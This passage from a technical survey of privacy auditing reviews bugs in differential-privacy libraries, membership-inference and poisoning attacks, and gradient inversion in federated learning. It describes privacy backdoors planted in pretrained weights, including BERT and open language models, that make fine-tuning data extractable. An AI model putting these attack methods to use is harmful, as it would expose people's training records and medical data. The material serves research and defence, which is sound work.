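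1. Record: the tool runs the program on a dataset D. Whenever the program adds noise, the tool stores the value before the noise, the declared sensitivity, the noisy result and the state of the random number generator.
2. Replay: the tool runs the program again on an adjacent dataset D′. Whenever the program asks for noise, the tool returns the noisy result from the first run and resets the random number generator to the stored state.
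3. Compare: the tool checks whether the program took the same path both times and whether the stored values differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

Reusing the noisy results makes the comparison possible. Later steps of a private program may depend on earlier noisy results, and fresh noise would then make the two runs diverge even if the program were correct. When both runs use the same noisy results, any difference outside the noise-adding steps must come from the data.

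Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count, and adds noise on the assumption that one record changes the result by 1. With three records in D and four in D′, the tool stores 6 and 8. These differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity of 1 is too low. The program adds half as much noise as it needs, and a claimed ε of 1 is really 2.

This version of the test assumes that the noise-adding components work correctly. If the developer doesn't trust one of them, the tool can run that component thousands of times on each of the two stored values and estimate its ε statistically. This takes much less computation than running the whole program that many times, and a standard accountant can combine the estimates with the known privacy loss of the trusted components.

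### Errors in twelve libraries

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations, although their summary table marks only 12. One of those, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the accounting too cautious and leaks nothing. They stopped testing each implementation once they found an error, so they may have missed others. Most of the code they tested fits regressions or generates synthetic data, but three of the libraries train neural networks with DP-SGD. Among these three, they found one error in Opacus and none in JAX-Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy.

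Several programs used the wrong sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change a result. Diffprivlib, IBM's library, fits a linear regression partly from the sum of squares of each feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 10, one person can change that sum by up to 100, but the code squared only the lower end of the range and got 0. Noise is proportional to sensitivity, so the program added none to this sum. SmartNoise's covariance calculation made a cleaned copy of the data with limits on extreme values, but then computed the result from the original data. One extreme record could therefore change the result by any amount, while the noise was only enough for the cleaned data.

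This kind of error can be introduced into code that was once correct. The JAM method chooses which statistics to measure by subtracting one error score from another. Replacing a record can raise one score by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the sensitivity of the difference is 4. The original research code used 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library used a smaller value, apparently because someone made a mistake when moving the code.

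Other programs made decisions based on the raw data. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine ran one differentially private calculation only if someone in the data had more than one entry in a sequence, such as two hospital visits. If only one person did, anyone who could tell that the calculation had run would know that this person's record was in the data, however much noise the calculation added. Diffprivlib's logistic regression read the list of possible labels from the training data, so a rare disease that only one patient had would be among the finished model's possible answers only if the data included that patient. The user should supply the list instead.

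MOSTLY AI's engine also undercounted its privacy loss. For some numeric columns, it ran one calculation to find the range and another to find the common values. Each used the full ε, so the total was 2ε, but the engine reported only ε.

The simplest way to break many of the programs was to enter NaN ("not a number"), the special value software uses for results such as zero divided by zero. A rule such as "if the age is above 100, change it to 100" does not catch NaN, because any comparison with NaN is false. The sum of the ages then becomes NaN and stays NaN after noise is added. If the record is not in the data, the output is an ordinary number, so the output reveals membership with certainty. Seven of the ten implementations that Cebere and colleagues tested mishandled NaN or infinite values, although the developers probably never intended to support them. Google's library either removed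 such values or stopped with an error before using any of the privacy budget.

The tool tests only the pairs of datasets it receives, and the developer has to mark by hand which variables should stay the same. It also misses rare failures. If a program leaks in one run out of 10,000, a thousand random runs have about a 10% chance of revealing the leak. The researchers used small synthetic tables and excluded software that runs across many machines. They reported the errors to the developers and gave them 60 days to release fixes, so newer versions may have fixed some of them.

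### Rounding and predictable noise

Some flaws come from the way computers represent numbers and generate noise. Privacy proofs usually assume that noise can take any value on a continuous scale, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A program that adds noise to 5 may therefore produce some results that it could never produce from 6. An attacker who sees one of these results can rule out any dataset whose true answer is 6, whatever the stated ε. Cebere and colleagues cite research on such floating-point flaws going back to 2012. Developers can avoid the problem by using noise designed for a fixed grid of values.

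Random number generators can also fail. An ordinary generator calculates its numbers from an internal state, so an attacker who learns that state can recompute the noise and subtract it. A private program therefore needs a generator whose output nobody can predict. Record-and-replay testing, however, requires a generator that the tool can reset, so developers who use hardware randomness have to replace it during the test. As a result, the test does not check the generator that users depend on.

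### Shuffled batches reported as independent samples

An audit can also refute a privacy claim when the code has no bugs but the developer used the wrong formula to calculate ε. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes independent sampling at every step, known as Poisson sampling. This method is slow because it produces batches of varying size and needs random access to the whole dataset. Many developers therefore shuffle the data instead but still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

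Poisson sampling and shuffling hide a record differently. Suppose each pass through the data has 100 steps and the sampling probability is 1%. With Poisson sampling, a given record has a 37% chance of not appearing in the pass. With shuffling it appears exactly once, so an observer who sees every update knows that one of the 100 used it.

The accounting depends heavily on this uncertainty. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps (100 passes over the data) with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Poisson sampling gave an ε of about 1.26. If the calculation ignores the random choice of batches and treats each pass as one release of the record's gradient with σ = 4, ε is about 13.2. With shuffling, ε can be no higher than that, but a developer has no proof that it is as low as 1.26.

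*How Private are DP-SGD implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) studied a simplified form of DP-SGD and found that, in some settings, the minimum leak from shuffling was well above the maximum leak from Poisson sampling. Annamalai and colleagues then measured the leak in actual training. They planted canary gradients, repeated the training many times with and without the target record, and varied how much control the attacker had over the other gradients.

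One audit found that the real ε was up to four times the reported one. One of its experiments tested a small image classifier trained on photos of clothing with a reported ε of 1. With batches of 100 photos, the audit found an ε of at least 3.46, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to at least about 32. With batches of 1,000, it found an ε of at least 0.96, which does not contradict the reported value.

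Two shortcuts made the leak worse. In partial shuffling, the program shuffles only part of the data at a time. In batch-then-shuffle, it forms the batches first and shuffles only their order. Each record then always shares a batch with the same other records, and an attacker who knows those records can recognise the batch. For a reported ε of 0.1, the audit found an ε of 0.29 with partial shuffling and 1.00 with batch-then-shuffle, which is ten times the reported value. Annamalai and colleagues found these shortcuts in 2.6% of the public code repositories they examined. Those repositories were for training without differential privacy, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

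The gaps often appeared only with small batches and powerful attackers, so they don't show that an outsider could identify people from a typical model trained with shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that differential privacy is supposed to hold in every setting and against the strongest attacker. They are right about claims of ε, because a developer who assumes a weaker attacker can state that assumption.

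The 2026 theorem by Ertan and van Dijk, which gave a minimum noise level for strong privacy, applies directly to shuffled batches. It can show that a claimed ε is too low, but it doesn't provide one that a developer could safely report. Developers who want the Poisson guarantee can use Poisson sampling, which Opacus supports.

### The Opacus normalisation dispute

Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, has a privacy flaw in how it scales gradients. After adding noise to the gradient sum, DP-SGD usually divides by the expected batch size, which Opacus calculates from the number of records in the dataset. Under add-or-remove adjacency, that number is private because it changes when one person joins. Chua and colleagues note that the scaling can be absorbed into the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. This is true if the divisor is a constant, such as 600, because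 dividing a noisy result by a constant cannot reveal anything new.

Suppose that every gradient is zero, so that each update is pure noise. Let N be the number of records and q the sampling probability. Each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation σC before the division by the expected batch size, and σC/(Nq) after it. With one extra record, the latter becomes σC/((N + 1)q), which is about 0.1% smaller when N = 1,000. This difference is too small to notice in one coordinate, but a large model has millions, and an observer can average their squares to estimate the noise level.

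The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart, and is 0 if they are identical. Here it is roughly n/N² per step, where n is the number of parameters and N is the number of records. With a million parameters and 1,000 records it is 1, which means the extra record shifts the average square by about 1.4 standard deviations. With 50,000 records it is only 0.0004, but the divergence adds up over the steps, so after 10,000 steps it would reach 4 for an observer who saw every update. Adding more noise doesn't help, because σ cancels out.

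Tudor Cebere reported the problem on Opacus's public issue tracker more than two years before the 2026 audit. According to Wang and colleagues, he found that on a small dataset the library's accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 while an audit gave about 2.5, and that the two agreed for large datasets. The 2026 audit found that Meta had still not fixed the problem. Cebere and colleagues classify it as a violation for small datasets and say the leak shrinks as the dataset grows.

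Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is more serious. They audited single training steps of four published methods, three of which use Opacus, and found that all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. The datasets had only four or five images, while the models had from 26,000 to more than a million parameters. The formula above predicts an enormous leak for so many parameters and so few records, so the result confirms the theory but is weak evidence about realistic training. The researchers explain that larger audits would have taken too much computation.

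For larger datasets, they calculated limits on the guarantee instead. On the 60,000 digits of MNIST, they found that the guarantee was noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by N × q. With σ = 10 and q = 0.005, the standard analysis limits the gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates to about 0.02 percentage points per step. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the pure-noise calculation gives about 1.1 points. An attacker would learn little from one such step, but a full training run has many steps.

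The paper's most important finding for current users is that rounding in Opacus usually removes the problem but can make it much worse. Recent versions round N × q down to a whole number (the paper's version table dates this to version 1.0, though another passage says version 1.5), and adding one record usually leaves that number unchanged. But if q is 0.005 and the dataset grows from 140,199 records to 140,200, the divisor rises from 700 to 701, a much larger relative change than one record in 140,199. In the formula, 700 then replaces N, and the divergence for the model with 1.5 million parameters is about 3 per step instead of 0.00008.

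At this sampling probability, only one dataset size in 200 is next to such a jump. Most users would therefore get the guarantee the accountant reports, but differential privacy must hold for every pair of adjacent datasets. Wang and colleagues calculated that, for this pair, the guarantee after 200 steps can be weaker than the accountant reports.

Some of their broader claims need qualification. They prove an actual violation only when q is 1, meaning that every record takes part in every step. For smaller q, they show that the guarantee they can prove is weaker than the claimed one, which does not establish a leak. They also acknowledge that an error in the analysis of one step does not by itself show that the total ε for a run is wrong.

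The effect disappears if N is public and fixed. Under replace-one adjacency, both datasets have the same number of records, so the program divides by the same number and the noise has the same scale. The developer must then calculate ε for replace-one adjacency, where one record can shift the gradient sum by up to 2C instead of C. The developer can also keep add-or-remove adjacency and choose both the divisor and the sampling probability without looking at the private data. Wang and colleagues also criticize the original 2016 version of DP-SGD, but their criticism does not apply to a program that fixes the divisor and sampling probability in advance.

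Opacus also has a setting that leaves the noisy sum undivided, and Wang and colleagues say this setting matches the standard analysis. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask the user for the dataset size. If the size is not public, they recommend that libraries estimate it with noise and count the privacy loss from that estimate.

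## Experiments that attack the finished model

Most outsiders can only query the finished model, whereas auditors can also plant canaries and watch the training. Experiments show that queries alone can be enough to identify some of the people in the training data. Encryption and secure aggregation don't prevent this, because they protect the data only during training. Of the three methods, only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals.

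### Comparing the target with other models

A model usually has a lower loss on a record from its training data than on a similar new one. The simplest membership test classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. This works badly because some records are easier than others for any model. A clear photo of a ship gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a blurry one may get a high loss even if it was.

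Modern tests correct for this with comparison models, also called shadow or reference models. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test, LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed.

1. Train: the attacker trains many models (128 in this case) on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Measure: the attacker computes every model's loss on the record and fits a normal distribution to each half, after rescaling the losses.
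3. Compare: the attacker computes the target model's loss on the record and calculates which of the two distributions fits it better, and by how much.

Suppose the loss averages 0.2 in the models trained with the record and 1.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 0.3, that value is about 400 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. If both groups had averaged 0.2, the attacker would have learned nothing from that loss.

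The average accuracy of such a test is a poor measure of the risk to individuals. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that identifies 20 members with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right 50.5% of the time. An attack with a tiny advantage on every record can have the same accuracy, but it can't identify anyone with confidence. Researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report what share of members the attack finds at that rate. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues found 7% of the members with comparison models. A single threshold for all records found 0.1%, which is no better than chance.

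Some researchers think even these figures exaggerate the threat. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the attack loses much of its advantage when developers take standard precautions against overfitting, which do not reduce the model's accuracy. The attack also flags different records as most vulnerable from run to run, although its ranking of records remains informative. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, and that membership tests rarely produce such inferences.

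### Risk per patient in seven clinical datasets

A successful attack on one target model does not show whether a particular person is at high risk or the attack was lucky. Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 target models for each of seven datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026). Two datasets contain chest X-rays, and the others contain skin photos, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. Each model was trained on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 100 others.

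For each record, the researchers compared how confident the two groups of models were in the correct answer. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With normally distributed (rescaled) confidences, it is

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

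where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the others, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because recognising one record is enough to identify the patient as a member.

Every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and the attack was almost always right about some of them, even though its average success was close to guessing. Measuring its success at a false positive rate of 0.01% did not reveal the problem either, because that figure still pools everyone's records. These patients were vulnerable even though Knolle and colleagues used standard methods to prevent overfitting. Chance does not explain the result, because with 100 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is only about 0.04. However, taking each patient's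 highest score slightly inflates the results for people with many records.

Larger models put more patients at risk. On the skin photos, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a large model pretrained on 14 million ordinary images. The exact increase is uncertain because the researchers chose the training settings for the small model and reused them for the larger ones. The skin dataset also has no patient identifiers, so they counted each image as a separate patient.

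Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 2.3 times as common among the vulnerable records as in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common and those of cancer patients 18% more common. In the mammograms, findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common, even though the models were trained only to estimate breast density. Most of the heavily exposed groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset. A small group contributes few similar records to training, so each one can affect the model more, but group size explained only part of the difference.

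An attacker normally needs the person's record to run the test, which rules out many strangers. But some patients remained vulnerable when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack also doesn't always need much computation. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models with a newer test that used one existing model for comparison, and got average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may explain part of this success. Learning that someone's record was in the training data may also do little harm if the data covers the general population.

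A follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), found that training on a patient's old records also changes the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even after their health has changed. The predictions may then depend on who the patient is instead of on signs of disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis even if no one attacks the model.

Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy on the electrocardiograms and mammograms. Smaller values of ε reduced the risk for patients, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores still exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies for one record. This is consistent with the proof, because the guarantee covered individual records and many patients had several. The researchers conclude that full protection requires a guarantee per patient. They also note that federated learning does not protect against this attack,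 because the attack needs only the trained model.

### Poisoned data that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add training data can make someone else's record easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues did this by turning an ordinary record into an outlier. To learn whether a certain photo of a ship is in the training data, the attacker adds several copies with the same wrong label, such as "frog". The model learns to label the photo "frog". If the correctly labelled original is also in the data, it shifts the model's prediction noticeably back towards "ship".

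In one example, the model was at least 99.98% confident in "ship" whether or not the photo was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, its confidence in "ship" was at most 2.4% without the original photo and between 0.4% and 28.5% with it. Any value above 2.4% therefore showed that the photo was in the training data.

Eight such copies in a training set of about 25,000 images raised the share of members found from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The photos that had been safest lost the most protection. Among the 5% that had been hardest to detect, four copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. Being ordinary therefore does little to protect a record from an attacker who singles it out. The attacker needs the target photo, or one that looks like it, before training begins.

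The same principle works on text. Tramèr and colleagues hid six-digit numbers in the Wikipedia articles used to train a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. An attacker who chose the text preceding the number and added 64 poisoned passages needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

In another experiment, two parties each supplied half of the training data, as two hospitals might with secure multi-party computation. One party gave all its images the same label. With the attack set to find half of the other party's members, this reduced the share of non-members it wrongly flagged from 24% to 3%. Multi-party computation would not have helped, because the cheating party could follow the protocol exactly. The protocol only prevents each party from learning more than the trained model reveals, and the false labels increase what the model reveals.

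Differential privacy limits such attacks because its guarantee also covers poisoned datasets. If δ is negligible, the proven limit on membership inference rules out a result of 59% at ε = 4, but not at ε = 8. Tramèr and colleagues recommend differential privacy for this reason but did not test it. They tested a less demanding method that caps each example's loss and adds no noise. A moderate cap weakened the attack on single photos but not the two-party attack, and the ordinary membership test still worked well.

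### Pretrained weights that trap fine-tuning data

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the supplier of the pretrained weights can make the weights store some of that data.

Feng and Tramèr's trap is a unit of the network that stays inactive for nearly all inputs. When an input does activate it, the gradient for the unit's weights is the input multiplied by some number, and the gradient for its bias (a constant added to the unit's sum) is that number. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5), the number is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The training step changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.5) and the bias by −1. Anyone who can compare the weights and bias before and after the step can recover the input by dividing the weight changes by the bias change. Later steps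 would normally overwrite these changes, so they designed the trap to switch off after storing one input.

Feng and Tramèr tampered with models before fine-tuning, then used the fine-tuned weights to recover dozens of training examples, including recognisable grey images from a vision model and nearly exact questions from BERT, Google's language model. The tampering made the models less accurate and sometimes ruined the fine-tuning. Recovering data is harder for an attacker who can only query the model, and Feng and Tramèr recovered whole images this way only from a small network, using fewer than 10,000 queries. But when they tampered with a model to target one known record, they could tell with 100% accuracy whether that record was in the fine-tuning data.

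DP-SGD's privacy guarantee still holds against such traps, but the attacker can learn almost as much as the guarantee allows. The proof assumes a worst case in which one parameter gets a large gradient only if the target record is present. Developers often accept a large ε because ordinary models seem far from this case, but the trap creates it at every training step. On small image classifiers, the measured leak came close to the proven limit even though the attacker could only query the final model. Feng and Tramèr conclude that an ε above 8, which one production system had used, is unsafe when the developer doesn't trust the source of the weights.

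Their reconstruction experiments updated all the model's weights. They did not test low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and less resource-intensive method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

A separate paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used tampered weights to strengthen membership tests on image and language models. It suggests that publishers provide checksums, short codes that show whether a download matches the original file. A checksum would expose an altered copy, but not a backdoor planted by the original publisher. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a dishonest publisher who planted a backdoor in a language model and later extracted other developers' fine-tuning data by querying their fine-tuned models. Under ideal conditions, the attack recovered nearly all the queries in the fine-tuning data. Adding differential privacy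 noise during fine-tuning did not fully stop it.

### Language models fine-tuned with differential privacy

Language models fine-tuned without differential privacy can reveal whether a record was in their fine-tuning data, even when the developer uses LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an attack AUC of 0.775 for such models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 comparison models and found that attacks can also succeed, to a limited extent, on pretraining data.

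With differential privacy, the average success of attacks falls close to guessing. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model using LoRA and DP-SGD, and every membership attack had an AUC near 0.5 at ε = 10. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attacked models that generate text by filling in many words at once, with an AUC of 0.512 at ε = 1 and 0.548 at ε = 10. These results are encouraging, but they are averages, and in the medical study averages hid a few people at very high risk. The ε in these experiments also covers only the fine-tuning data, because the models were pretrained without differential privacy, unlike VaultGemma, which Google trained with it from the start.

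Models trained with the same ε can reveal very different amounts of secret information. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with the same ε but different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps, and kept only the models that performed well. In one test, the secrets were the genres of invented authors. When asked for them directly, some versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, trained at ε = 8, revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed almost none.

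This result does not break the guarantee, which protected single training samples. Paraphrases had made the dataset four times its original size, and by group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 8 for one sample weakens to ε = 32 for four. The result does mean that testing one model at ε = 8 cannot certify another with the same ε. Hu and colleagues also found that choosing settings for the best accuracy often increased memorisation.

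Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, combined poisoning with a search for secrets such as Social Security numbers. The attacker adds copies of a form with random wrong numbers to the training data, designed so that training raises the model's loss on them. The attacker can then identify the true number because it is the only one nearby with a low loss. With poisoned data alone, the attack extracted up to 86% of secrets from language models trained without differential privacy.

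DP-SGD stopped the models from producing the secrets. But Al Mamun and colleagues report that an attacker who can query the loss can still find a secret by looking for a candidate with a much lower loss than its neighbours. They say the attack works at values of ε that leave the model useful, and conclude that DP-SGD does not protect against such attacks.

The differential privacy guarantee covers loss queries as well as generated text, so that conclusion is too broad. Suppose a random nine-digit number occurs in only one record. Without that record, an attacker would have a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. With ε = 8, the record can raise this to at most about three in a million, plus δ. The attack can do better only if the secret occurs in several records, the attacker can narrow down the candidates in some other way, or the program leaks more than its stated ε. Short secrets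 get much less protection. For a random four-digit PIN, the same ε would allow a success rate of about 30%.

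## Experiments that recover training data from federated updates

In plain federated learning, even an honest-but-curious server can learn far more about a client's data from the client's updates than from the finished model. Researchers have recovered exact sentences from the updates of some language models, but attempts to recover photos from the updates of modern image models have mostly failed. These results depend heavily on the model, the batch size and the attack, so a failed attack doesn't show that the data is safe.

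### Dividing one gradient by another

The simplest leak needs only a linear layer with a bias, a common building block of neural networks. Each unit in the layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias b. With three inputs, the result is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes as z increases. Raising b by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is g. Raising w₁ by that amount raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. The same holds for the other weights, so each weight's gradient equals the bias gradient times that weight's input.

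Suppose a layer receives the input (2, −1, 3) while a client is training, and the bias gradient is 0.5. The client's update then contains the weight gradients (1, −0.5, 1.5), which the server can divide by 0.5 to recover (2, −1, 3). If the layer is the first in the network, that input is the training example. Feng and Tramèr's tampered models relied on the same division, but an ordinary model can also leak data this way.

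A batch of two examples mixes the inputs. Suppose the other input is (−2, 3, 1) with a bias gradient of 1.5, which gives weight gradients of (−3, 4.5, 1.5). The server receives only the sums, (−2, 4, 3) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum gives (−1, 2, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that these shares always add up to 1, although some can be negative. Every unit therefore gives a point on the straight line through the two inputs, so the server can find the line but not where the inputs lie on it.

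A ReLU unit outputs zero when z is negative, so an example that makes z negative adds nothing to the unit's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, the division returns that example exactly. The server can then calculate what this example contributed to the other units' gradients and subtract it. In the mixed unit above, subtracting (1, −0.5, 1.5) and 0.5 leaves (−3, 4.5, 1.5) and 1.5, and dividing the first by the second gives the other input.

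Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeat this subtraction until no new examples appear. Without altering the model, they recovered 94–100% of the photos in batches of up to 128. The best earlier passive attack recovered about 65 photos on a network of the same width. However, their attack requires the client to send the gradient of a single batch, and it requires a first layer in which every ReLU unit takes the whole image as input. Most modern image models don't start with such a layer.

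### Searching for data that matches the gradient

In gradient matching, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, the server searches for data that would have produced the update it received. The method does not require a particular kind of layer.

1. Guess: the server starts with a random image.
2. Compare: it calculates the gradient that the shared model gives for this image and measures how much it differs from the client's gradient.
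3. Adjust: it changes the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, then goes back to the comparison. A typical attack repeats this about 10,000 times.

The 2019 demonstration used LeNet, a small early image network. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead of their exact values and penalised grainy images, which made the attack work on larger photos and deeper networks. Most later versions use the same search but give the attacker more information or a model that is easier to attack.

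The search can fail because it gets stuck or because many different images produce nearly the same gradient. Better optimisation might solve the first problem, but not the second.

### Two recent tests

Two recent papers differ sharply on how much training data can be recovered from updates. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a server is unlikely to recover photos from modern models by gradient matching, even when the client trains on a single photo. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered up to 80.2% of private sentences word for word, even after the updates of several clients had been averaged. The table compares their main experiments.

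| | Valadi and colleagues: photos | Shrikanth and colleagues: text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five image classifiers: Swin-T, SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | Three language models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B |
| Attacker | A server that sees one client's gradient | A client that sees the average gradient and subtracts its own |
| Other knowledge | The model and the photo's correct label | The model, the learning rate and the number of clients |
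| Batch size | 1 photo, or 2 in one test | 32 to 4,096 texts in total, from 4 to 32 clients |
| Size of each example | 224 × 224 pixels | 8 or 16 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Local steps | 1 | 1, with more in a separate test |
| Measure of success | A similarity score and visual inspection | Every token correct and in the right order |

### Photos from modern image models

Of the five classifiers, only Swin-T yielded a reconstruction with recognisable structure. Its similarity score was 0.387, where 1 means the images are identical. When the client trained on two photos instead of one, the score fell to 0.108 and the result was almost pure noise. Valadi and colleagues also judged the images by eye, because the score alone can mislead. ConvNeXt-T's reconstruction, for example, scored 0.343 but showed only traces of the photo's colours.

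Small design choices had large effects on what could be recovered. Tests with batches of 16 small photos compared two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, that differ mainly in the order of operations within each block. Only one version revealed recognisable content.

Another factor was batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network. It uses the mean and spread of the client's current batch in training mode, and fixed values from earlier training in inference mode. The resistant ResNet-18 became vulnerable in inference mode, as did YOLOv8-nano, a network that locates objects in photos. Two other object detectors resisted in both modes. Clients normally train YOLOv8 in training mode, so this weakness may rarely matter in practice.

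Batch normalisation can also help the attacker. Clients often send a running mean that combines 90% of the server's previous value with 10% of their own batch's mean. If the server sent out 2.0 and receives 2.1, the mean of the client's batch was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3. Using these exact values improved the similarity score on the vulnerable ResNet-18 from 0.030 to 0.054.

To find out why attacks failed, the researchers moved in small steps from random noise towards the true photo. At each step, they checked whether moving towards the photo reduced the gradient mismatch more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the three object detectors in training mode, at least one random move did better in 88–97% of cases, so the mismatch was almost no help in finding the photo.

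The attack failed in a different way on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, which the researchers had adapted to small photos. It failed even though moving towards the true photo was almost always the best option. When the search started from a noisy copy of the photo, the result was only as good as that copy. This suggests that many images match the gradient about equally well.

These results don't rule out stronger attacks. The researchers tested one photo per setting and did not let the attacker use information from another model about what photos look like. GradViT, an earlier attack they mention, used such information to reconstruct photos of the same size from vision transformers. Their conclusion also may not apply to medical imaging, which often uses small networks and low-resolution images like those they found vulnerable.

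Rounding error can make an attack fail. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the mismatch varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the path to the true photo, so the attack produced a uniform image until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic.

### Sentences from language models

Shrikanth and colleagues combine the word leak that McMahan and colleagues had noticed with a search for whole sentences.

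1. List the tokens: the attacker looks for nonzero rows in the gradient of the model's input word table. In one test, this revealed 866 of 921 tokens with no false ones.
2. Build sentences: the attacker extends partial sentences with tokens from the list. It prefers continuations that sound fluent and fit the gradient of the model's output layer. That layer is linear, so its gradient is a weighted sum of its inputs, which are the model's internal states just before each token. The attacker can calculate the same state for its own partial sentence and compare.
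3. Verify: it calculates the gradient that a candidate sentence would produce and checks whether the observed gradient contains it at a consistent strength.
4. Subtract: it removes the gradients of the verified sentences and starts again, as in the attack on ReLU units.

In one test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film reviews of up to 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 reviews exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78%. When the researchers switched off the comparison with the output layer, the attack recovered none, so the model's ability to predict fluent English was not enough on its own to reconstruct the texts.

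A server with access to individual updates would have an easier task, because it could attack each client's 32 reviews separately. When the average covered only 32 texts of 8 tokens each, the attack recovered 91–100% of them in about a minute on one graphics processor. Secure aggregation would not have stopped the attack, which used only the average.

The 80.2% figure is the best result for averages with about four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values that represent each token. Recovery approached zero for the largest averages. The paper's results for longer texts also contradict its claim that every sentence the attack accepts is exact. When emails could be up to 64 tokens long, 80% of the accepted sentences were exact, and when they could be up to 96 tokens long, 67% were.

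The attack was much weaker on other types of language model. In Pythia and GPT-J, the two main parts of each processing block read the same input. In GPT-2 and Mistral, one part reads the other's output, so some of the attack's calculations no longer apply. A reduced version recovered 15 of 96 short texts from GPT-2 and 7 of 32 from Mistral-7B. With 512 texts in the average, it recovered none from GPT-2.

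Earlier attacks had recovered text from the updates a server receives. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) reconstructed single sentences from batches of up to 128 sentences. *DAGER*, by Petrov and colleagues (2024), was the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly. Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no exact sentences in their tests, but the comparison is harsh because DAGER cannot recover the last token when a model is trained to predict the next one, so even an otherwise perfect sentence counted as a failure.

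### Why text may be easier to recover

Text differs from photos mainly in that it consists of tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can test guesses exactly, as DAGER does. In the earlier example with two inputs, every unit's weight gradient was a weighted sum of the same two inputs. A language model turns each token into a known list of numbers, so the attacker can go through the vocabulary and check which lists could be part of such a sum. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values that can all vary, and the attacker has no list of possible photos to check.

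Text attacks used to seem less threatening because text is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A photo with slightly wrong colours is still recognisable, but Gao, Xie and colleagues note in *Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning* that a few wrong tokens can spoil a text. Searches that adjust numbers gradually, as gradient matching does with pixels, therefore worked poorly on text. The fixed vocabulary became an advantage once attackers could test whole tokens and sentences.

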